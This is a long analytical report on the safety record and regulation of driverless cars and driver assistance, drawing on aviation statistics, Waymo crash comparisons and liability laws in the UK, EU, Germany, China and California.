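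A reader of Koopman's article raised a broader objection, asking whether worse driving in a few rare situations is worth accepting if the cars prevent many deaths overall. It might be, if the only alternative were to take the cars off the road entirely. But Austin asked Waymo to stop only at certain times of day, and California's restriction covered only freeways. Waymo could keep whatever safety advantage it has on other trips while it worked on the failures.

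Long experience on the road is also less reassuring than it seems, because Waymo's cars have used many versions of the software. They had driven more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The school bus defect couldn't have appeared in the miles driven before August 2025, because the release that caused it didn't exist yet.

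The lack of collisions in the 11 autumn incursions is not very reassuring. If one incursion in ten led to a collision, and incursions were independent, there would still be about a 31% chance of no collisions in 11. Waymo was carrying passengers on more than half a million trips a week by then, but most never went near a closed freeway lane. To judge the June remedy, the DMV would therefore need to know how many closures the cars met before and after it, and how many they handled correctly.

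## What fleet statistics show about design and recurrence

An investigation can establish how a failure happened, but measuring how often failures happen requires statistics. These are better for aircraft than for cars, because airlines have counted their flights for decades and the destruction of an airliner is unlikely to go unrecorded.

### Aircraft with limits in the software

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations. Generation 3, from 1980, has electronic displays and navigation computers. Generation 4, which began with the A320 in 1988, is fly-by-wire, with software limits that help prevent loss of control.

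| Accidents per million flights, average for the ten years to 2025 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents of all kinds | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal loss of control | 0.06 | 0 |
| Fatal flight into terrain | 0.01 | 0 |

Over the whole history of both generations, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. The zero in the table is also fairly reliable. If generation 4 made about 150 million flights in those ten years, roughly half its total since 1988, having no such accidents would be unlikely unless the true rate was below about 0.02 per million flights, a third of the generation 3 rate.

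These figures support having limits, but they can't show whether hard limits are better than soft ones, because the whole generation, including Boeing's aircraft with soft limits, had no fatal loss of control in the decade.

The figures also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the limits. Generation 4 aircraft are newer on average, and the airlines that can afford them may have better training, better maintenance and safer airports. The 91% figure also compares accidents from the 1980s with accidents from the 2010s, when flying was safer overall. The ten-year averages avoid this problem but don't account for differences between airlines.

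Airbus makes most of the aircraft in generation 4 and also decides what to count, which affects the result in several ways:

- Its loss-of-control category leaves out accidents caused mainly by a system failure. If a faulty limit made an aircraft crash, the accident might not count against the limits.
- It leaves out test flights, and so the A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 while its crew was checking the stall limit.
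- It puts the 737 MAX in generation 3. At about 14 million flights a year, the generation 3 rate means eight or nine fatal losses of control in the decade, and the two MAX crashes may be among them.
- It leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators hadn't yet established the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 fatal accident rate from 0.04 to about 0.05.

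None of these choices is unreasonable, and together they probably couldn't explain a difference this large. But an independent body should make the comparison.

A low rate can also hide a repeated failure. On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia A320 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. While trying to clear a recurring fault, the crew had cut power to two flight computers, which disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall limit. The co-pilot then pulled the stick back until the aircraft stalled, much as the pilot of Air France flight 447 had done five years earlier. Both crashes happened before the decade covered by the table, so neither affects the zero it shows.

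### Warning pilots about the ground

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the ridge. United alerted its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA soon required airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system. The original version used a radio altimeter, which measures the distance straight down, and warned the pilots to pull up if the ground was rising towards them too fast. It couldn't detect a cliff ahead. When an American Airlines 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the warning came only about 12 seconds before impact. A later version, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map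 of the ground and can warn much earlier.

Airbus reports that the rate of fatal flights into terrain is 87% lower for third-generation airliners than for second-generation ones. For all airliners, the rate has fallen by 94% in 20 years, while the share of flights with terrain warnings and navigation computers rose from 68% to 99%.

The equipment probably didn't cause the 94% fall in the rate of these crashes alone. If it prevented 95% of them and nothing else changed, its spread would have cut the rate by about 83%. To account for the whole fall, it would have had to prevent about 99%, which seems too high for a system that depends on a crew reacting in time. Better approach procedures, satellite navigation and training probably helped too.

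Even so, this is a large improvement from a design that leaves the pilot in full control. A terrain warning alerts the crew to a danger they didn't know about, early enough to act, and the required response is nearly always to climb. The pilots of the 737 MAX had to work out what was wrong before they could respond, so the success of terrain warnings is not a good argument for relying on pilots in general.

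### Whether airlines learn from failures

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to find out whether an airline learns more from past failures with varied causes or similar ones. They measured learning as a later fall in the airline's rate of accidents and incidents, after controlling for other influences.

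Airlines whose earlier failures had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that managers who see a single familiar cause can settle for an easy answer, such as blaming the pilot, whereas a mixture of causes makes them search more widely. The effect appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which have simpler operations. More complex airlines improved through other companies' experience and general advances in technology.

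This is some evidence that Elish's moral crumple zone does practical harm, because a company that stops investigating once it finds the operator's mistake may leave other causes unfixed. The evidence is indirect, since Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes, not whether anyone was punished, and airlines that investigate thoroughly may both find more causes and have fewer accidents.

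*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) uses US airline data from 1990 to 2007. It predicts the number of accidents with a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which compares each airline with itself over time so that lasting differences between airlines don't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

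Part of the improvement after an accident could be chance, since an airline that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. Chance can't easily explain why airlines improved after other companies' accidents, or why only the obvious near misses had an effect.

The icing incidents before flight 447 ended safely and led to no compulsory change, which fits the finding about near misses. A company could just as easily dismiss an incident in which its driverless car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, particularly if it judges safety by counting collisions.

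### Reporting without punishment

The TWA crash also led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA first tried to collect reports of mistakes itself in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it reports, and its staff remove the names, look for hazards and alert the people who can correct them.

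The FAA cannot use these reports to punish the person who sent them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, the agency normally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation within ten days.

People often argue that freedom from punishment leads to learning, and there is good support for the first step, that people report more mistakes when they are protected. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, which may explain some of the increase, but compulsory reporting can't achieve much if people are afraid to report.

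Whether reporting reduces accidents is much harder to test. Every American airline has had access to ASRS since 1976, so there is no comparable group without it. The number of reports can't serve as an accident rate either, because it rises when people become more willing to report. Reports also can't prevent accidents unless somebody acts on them, which didn't happen in time for flight 447.

Punishment doesn't always prevent learning, since the airlines in both studies improved after accidents that could bring lawsuits and penalties. The case for protection from punishment is strongest for an individual's honest mistake that nobody else would have noticed, and weaker for a company that already has a recording of everything its cars do. Cruise had such a recording and didn't tell officials about the dragging.

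### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

The largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

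Waymo's staff produced these figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 977 crashes of automated cars that companies had reported to NHTSA. Companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, which they compared with police records from the same areas.

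| | Waymo's comparison | Teoh and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| 95% confidence interval | About 79% to 85%, calculated from the crash counts | 68% to 89% |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |

For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval from 60% to 75%. This check is useful but not fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

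The close agreement on injuries is partly a coincidence, since the two benchmarks for human drivers differ so much. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS one is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's adjustments are sensible, but they have a large effect on the result. Without the one for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

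About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the share of crashes that injured someone for automated and human-driven cars, and estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Empty cars can't explain everything, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and airbags in its cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

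Human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so comparing Waymo with them can show whether it makes today's streets safer, but not whether its cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. A comparison of insurance claims partly accounts for another difference, the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars with modern safety equipment, and 92% fewer than cars in general.

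These results apply only to Waymo, because no national rule makes companies publish their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that without mileage figures, a count of crashes mixes how well a system drives with how much it drives. Jang avoids this problem by comparing the proportions of different crash types. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

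Jang also found a reason to be careful with companies' descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model given only the company's description identified just 7 of them.

### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues in 17 American states. On freeways, cars with automatic braking and a collision warning hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them.

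Adding Nissan's Level 2 system seemed to cut these crashes by another 26%. But Cicchino found a larger apparent benefit, 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use such systems. The system can't prevent crashes while it is switched off, so something else about those cars or their owners probably explains the difference. The cars may have had better headlights, for example.

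On BMWs, Level 2 automation made no clear difference to how often cars drifted out of their lane. The estimate was an 11% reduction, but the confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a safety benefit and that people should think of these systems as a convenience.

The study covers early systems, and it doesn't show that they are dangerous. Cicchino knew which cars had the automation but not whether it was on when they crashed. Even a very good system might have little effect on the total number of crashes, because only about 6% of American crashes happen on interstate highways and are of a kind it could prevent.

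Insurance claims are also lower for cars with features that intervene briefly and leave the driving to the driver. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which is part of the same organisation as IIHS, compared claims for Mazdas with different sets of features. Claims Journal (2026) reports that front emergency braking alone was associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries. Larger sets were associated with bigger reductions, of up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Some of those sets included adaptive cruise control, so they weren't purely emergency systems.

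This is consistent with the experiments on attention, since drivers using Level 2 automation may watch the road less carefully, which would offset some of the software's benefit.

China has far more assisted cars but lacks comparable crash-rate data. For *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched news and government reports from January 2015 to August 2025. They counted 4,669 crashes in which a driver was using Level 1 or Level 2 automation, and 324,869 other crashes.

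| Share of reported crashes | With automation in use | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At night | 65.3% | 29.1% |
| On expressways | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| Distracted driving, among human factors | 28.7% | 9.8% |

This pattern may arise because drivers use automation more on long night journeys and reporters find a distracted driver in an automated car more newsworthy, so it doesn't prove that automation distracts drivers or fails in the dark. Automation was in use in only 1.4% of the crashes, although cars with these systems made up 68% of the Chinese fleet by the end of 2025. Most cars in earlier years didn't have it and many reports wouldn't mention it, so the low share doesn't show that automation is extraordinarily safe.

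The study's details are also unreliable, so it is more useful for raising questions than for measuring risk. Only about a quarter of the automated crashes had a recorded time of day, and the paper's tables give a total of 2,258 automated crashes instead of 4,669.

### How a safer fleet can repeat one mistake

In December 2025, as Waymo prepared its school bus recall, it reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. By June 2026 the figure had risen to 95%, but in the meantime its cars had also driven into closed freeway lanes. A fleet can have fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still make errors like these, as an invented example shows.

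Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles in a year and encounters 2,000 closed lanes. It enters 20 of them, whereas human drivers would enter two. One entry in ten injures somebody.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes entered | 2 | 20 |
| Injury crashes in closed lanes | 0.2 | 2 |
| All other injury crashes | 380 | 70 |
| Total injury crashes | 380.2 | 72 |

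The fleet is ten times worse than human drivers at closed lanes, but it has 81% fewer injury crashes overall. If the company removed that flaw completely, its injury crashes would fall from 72 to 70. Nobody could detect that improvement, because chance can easily move a total of that size by 15 in either direction.

Waymo's comparison couldn't have included the closed-lane failures. It covers only surface streets, because the company didn't yet have enough freeway miles for a fair test. It also counts only crashes, and the cars hit nobody in the closed lanes.

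The overall crash rate is still the right figure for deciding whether a city is better off with the cars, but a road worker behind a row of cones gains very little from the crashes the fleet avoids at intersections.

### The data missing after a fix

As with Waymo's failures around school buses and closed lanes, the public seldom learns how many chances to fail the cars had before and after a remedy. Showing that a remedy worked can take many such chances. If a fleet passes 300 closed lanes in a row without entering one, its operator can be about 95% confident that the cars now fail less than once in 100 closures. Showing that they fail less than once in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a failure.

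Mileage for each software version is also missing. Waymo combines data from all its releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for measuring its overall record, but a serious new flaw would take a long time to show up in the average. For driver assistance, NHTSA still hasn't published a comparison based on the mileage it requested from Tesla.

Federal crash reports can't fill these gaps, because companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the damage threshold for reporting minor crashes. The change excludes many trivial scrapes but also some early warnings, and a fall in reports after that date may not reflect a fall in crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system "isn't good enough to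 allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. That would let researchers calculate crash rates for every company within weeks. To check a particular remedy, NHTSA would also need the software version, the date each car received it, and how often the cars encountered the situation the remedy was meant to handle.

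## Laws that assign responsibility by who is in control

Courts and regulators handled most of the crashes described so far under laws written for human drivers and ordinary products. Several legislatures have since passed laws for automated cars that specify in advance who is responsible for a failure, usually based on whether a person or the software was in control.

These laws can be compared by applying them to one crash, in which a car runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. In the first version, a man in the driver's seat is supervising the car's driver assistance. In the second, the car is a driverless taxi. Each law has to determine who pays the pedestrian, whom the state can punish, and who must stop other cars with the same software from running red lights.

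### While a person is supervising

In the first version, the man is legally the driver almost everywhere. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a car travels autonomously only if nobody is watching it or its surroundings so they can step in immediately, so a supervised car doesn't qualify, however well it drives. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026) describes a similar position in Germany and Japan. The man can therefore be charged with running the light, and his insurer will usually pay the pedestrian.

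The duty to prevent repeat failures is much weaker. In the United States, NHTSA can press for a recall, as it did with Autopilot, but no federal rule specifies how a Level 2 system must keep its driver attentive. After investigating two fatal crashes, the NTSB recommended in March 2026 that NHTSA regulate these systems. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reported that summer that NHTSA had not yet responded.

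From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to UK users may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only for cars that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Tesla probably could not sell a Level 2 driver-assistance system there as Full Self-Driving. A more accurate name may reduce misplaced trust, but drivers can still lose focus.

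The man could also sue the carmaker, but the company holds the evidence he would need. In China, most product liability claims over assisted driving have failed, according to *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance*, because drivers often couldn't get the data or prove that the system caused the crash. Even when courts order disclosure, companies frequently cite security or confidentiality and withhold part of the data.

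### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive should make such claims easier to prove. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so cars sold earlier generally stay under the 1985 directive. Under both directives, the maker of a defective product is liable even if it wasn't careless. The new one expressly treats software as a product, so a company that supplies only the driving software can be liable too.

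The pedestrian's claim would go through these steps:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a video of the car running the light.
2. The court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, including the car's recordings, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also does so if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, or if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
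4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
5. The maker can try to disprove anything the court has presumed.

These rules help most in the driverless version, because a driverless car that runs a red light has fairly obviously malfunctioned. With driver assistance, the maker can reply that the system worked as described and the man was supposed to brake. The court would then have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect, given how the maker presented the car and how people could foreseeably use it. The directive therefore doesn't settle whether a car that relies on a person to notice its mistakes is defective.

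If the pedestrian does prove a defect, the driver's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes her. In the Benavides case, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a victim could collect the full amount from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. If a careless driver is himself injured, his own fault can reduce his compensation.

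The directive also changes who answers for updates. Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. A maker can no longer use this defence if its own update introduced the defect, or if it failed to supply an update that the car needed to stay safe. The first exception would cover an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. The second gives makers a financial reason to fix old cars as well as new ones.

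But the directive only provides compensation, and courts can't order a recall under it. The directive may make companies slightly more reluctant to announce a recall, because courts can consider one when they decide whether a product was defective. A maker can also generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

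In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that somebody's carelessness with an AI system had caused their injury. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A pedestrian who wants to sue a taxi operator for careless operation, rather than a maker for a defect, therefore still depends on national law.

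### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The British law gives a company the driver's legal role in a driverless taxi. The transport secretary can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal on the road. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The same company could fill both roles.

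Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the pedestrian first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) notes that the insurer can limit its liability if somebody changed the software without permission or failed to install a required update. This gives owners a reason to install fixes.

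Under the 2024 Act, the government can respond to the red-light violation itself by fining the self-driving entity, making it compensate road users, or suspending the car's authorisation. It can also issue a compliance notice requiring the entity to make "similar traffic infractions" less likely across all the cars it is responsible for. That wording is useful because it concerns what the cars do. After Waymo's incomplete school bus fix, a notice of this kind would have remained unsatisfied until the cars stopped passing buses. The government can't use these sanctions against the entity if the operator's own failings were the sole cause of the violation.

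The penalties are much heavier for companies that hide safety problems. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information it has required, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody. Managers who agreed to the deception can also be guilty, and so can the person the company nominated to answer for its information. The criminal case over Cruise's false crash report ended in a fine for the company, but under the British law individuals can also be sent to prison.

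The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out how to reduce risk, without establishing blame or liability. They would do for automated cars what air accident investigators do for aircraft. A compliance notice binds one company, but inspectors can publish findings that other companies can use, which could help prevent the same failure in other designs.

Very little of this is in force. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026, and in October techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that officials still had to analyse the responses. Parliament does not appear to have approved the statement since. Operators have been able to apply for passenger service permits since May, and Simmons & Simmons expected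 the first pilot services to carry passengers by the end of the year. No court has yet been able to apply the Act's main rules on responsibility to a crash.

The draft statement requires automated cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver. The Act separately requires that they make British roads safer overall. A fleet that rarely crashes but keeps driving into closed lanes could meet the overall requirement and still fail the comparison with a careful driver. The draft sets no numerical targets, so the outcome for such a fleet will depend largely on officials' judgment.

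### Owners and supervisors in Germany and China

Germany has allowed driverless operation in approved areas since 2021. The pedestrian would claim against the car's keeper, the person or company that runs it, who is liable without fault and must have insurance. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* describes German makers as liable while the system drives, but it leaves out the keeper's liability. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues explain in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles* that the owner remains strictly liable and the maker may have to share the cost afterwards.

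German law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each car continuously. If the taxi proposed crossing the junction and the supervisor approved without looking properly, the supervisor would deserve some blame. If it ran the light without requesting approval, the supervisor had no chance to stop it. The keeper's insurance has to cover the supervisor, but it can't protect them from prosecution or becoming a moral crumple zone. The British Act reduces this risk by giving the equivalent duties to a licensed operator, which would normally be a company.

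China had no national law on liability for automated cars in January 2026, when *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* appeared. Eleven cities had introduced their own rules in the previous two years, so the result of the test case depends on the city. Roussou and colleagues report that in Shenzhen, the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 car has to pay even if the car was at fault. If the car is fully driverless, its owner or manager pays and can then try to recover the money from the maker if the car was defective. In Beijing, liability depends on whether the automated system was switched on. Wuhan and part of Shanghai tend to hold the company responsible when the car has no driver.

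In Shenzhen, the driver pays the victim first and can then seek the money back from the maker, so the victim is paid quickly. But a driver who has paid for a software error must prove a defect to recover the money, and Chinese drivers have usually failed to do so. If the claim fails, the maker pays nothing and has less reason to fix the software.

### California and Congress

When a driverless car runs a red light, police have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the DMV considers it when deciding on the company's permit. Companies must also be able to clear their cars from an area within two minutes when the authorities ask.

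The notices could document failures that cause no crash, which federal crash reports miss, but only if an officer sees the failure. The permit is the stronger tool because the DMV can use it to restrict a whole fleet, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. The pedestrian would get no compensation through either one and would still have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

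The table compares the laws for the driverless version.

| Law | Who pays the pedestrian | Whom the state can punish | Who must prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, once fully in force | The insurer, which can recover the money | The self-driving entity or operator | The self-driving entity, under a compliance notice |
| EU directive | The maker, if the car was defective | Nobody, because it covers only compensation | Nobody directly, but the maker pays for harm from missing updates |
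| Germany | The keeper, through an insurer | A supervisor or company that broke its own duties | The keeper, maker and supervisor, each in part |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager | The owner or manager | Unclear, because makers' duties after sale are poorly defined |
| California | The company, if the pedestrian wins or settles | The company, mainly through its permit | The company, under pressure from the DMV and NHTSA |

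A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would require a maker to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk, for each version of its software. The maker would have to explain in the safety case how its cars respond to school buses and emergency vehicles and obey local traffic laws. Waymo would have had to write a new one for the software release that introduced its school bus defect. That probably would not have caught the defect, since the company would have been assessing its own work and NHTSA would have seen the document only on request.

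The bill would also make companies report their total automated mileage every quarter for five years. These figures would help researchers calculate crash rates, but not check whether a particular fix had worked. States could no longer require their own reports of the same crashes, although they would keep control of traffic law and insurance. The bill would leave the pedestrian's right to sue intact, and it doesn't cover Level 2 systems.

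The SELF DRIVE Act has not become law. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that a House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, but that the full committee then passed part of a larger transport package without any major provisions on automated vehicles. The House transport committee did approve a separate highway bill with rules for driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that this bill would give makers the human driver's duties while leaving liability to the courts. It never reached a vote of the whole House, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicts that the new Congress will negotiate the next one. The SELF DRIVE Act doesn't appear to have advanced since June and will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, unless the current one passes it first.

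### Who answers during a handover

Level 3, or conditional automation, lies between the two versions of the test case, because the person has to take over only when the car signals them to. Roussou and colleagues find that responsibility is hardest to assign at this level, because control can pass between the car and the person seconds before a crash.

The British Act covers this in the most detail. It calls the person the user-in-charge and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is on. A request to take over starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during it, and must also deal safely with a user-in-charge who doesn't respond.

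The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. UN rules for one type of Level 3 system require the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it begins stopping on its own, except in an emergency. Most drivers in the experiments responded faster than that, but a few took more than twice as long. The table assumes a ten-second period and applies the rules in the UK Parliament's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024).

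| What happens after the request | Is the user-in-charge protected from prosecution? |
|---|---|
| The car runs the red light after six seconds | Yes, because the period hasn't ended |
| The person takes over after eight seconds, too late to stop at the light | Yes, if the car caused the problem and they then drove carefully and competently |
| Nobody takes over, and the car runs the light after 12 seconds | Probably, because the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
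| Nobody takes over, and the car stops safely but illegally after 12 seconds | Probably not |

The rule in the second row protects a driver who gets control only when it's too late to use it. The rule in the third row also prevents the company from escaping responsibility just by asking for help and waiting ten seconds.

The weak point in the British law is that a user-in-charge who claims immunity has to prove that they had that role and that the transition period hadn't ended. The evidence will be in the car's data, but *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* notes that Britain has no consistent rules on who must store or disclose it. The detailed rules still to come could fix this. German law already requires cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system asks the driver to take over.

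The transition period also doesn't help if the car fails without detecting the fault and never issues a request. Under the British Act, the user-in-charge remains protected. A German driver must take over even without a request when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope, and under the American bill the person is likewise expected to respond to an evident failure. This duty seems reasonable for a burst tyre, but less so for a missed red light, because the law has allowed the person to look away from the road.

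Roussou and colleagues want the EU to adopt a protected reaction period during which fault cannot shift to the person. A fixed period would be clearer than the law in most American states, where, Greenberg Traurig warns, both the maker and the driver may be liable if a request to take over comes late or the driver doesn't respond. However, some drivers will need longer than any practical period would allow. It would be better to have cars that can stop safely without the driver's help, and a law that holds the maker responsible if they don't.

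There is some evidence that carmakers are avoiding Level 3, but little that liability is the reason. Greenberg Traurig states that some have retreated from it "precisely because of this liability risk", but names none. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz left its own out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. Press reports attributed these decisions mainly to high costs and weak demand. Those costs include the damages a carmaker expects to pay, so liability may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

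These laws give makers a reason to prefer Level 2. A company that tells drivers they may look away takes on responsibility for the driving, while one that sells nearly the same software but tells them to keep watching leaves most of that responsibility with the driver. To remove that advantage, legislators would have to make Level 2 makers answer for drivers' foreseeable inattention.
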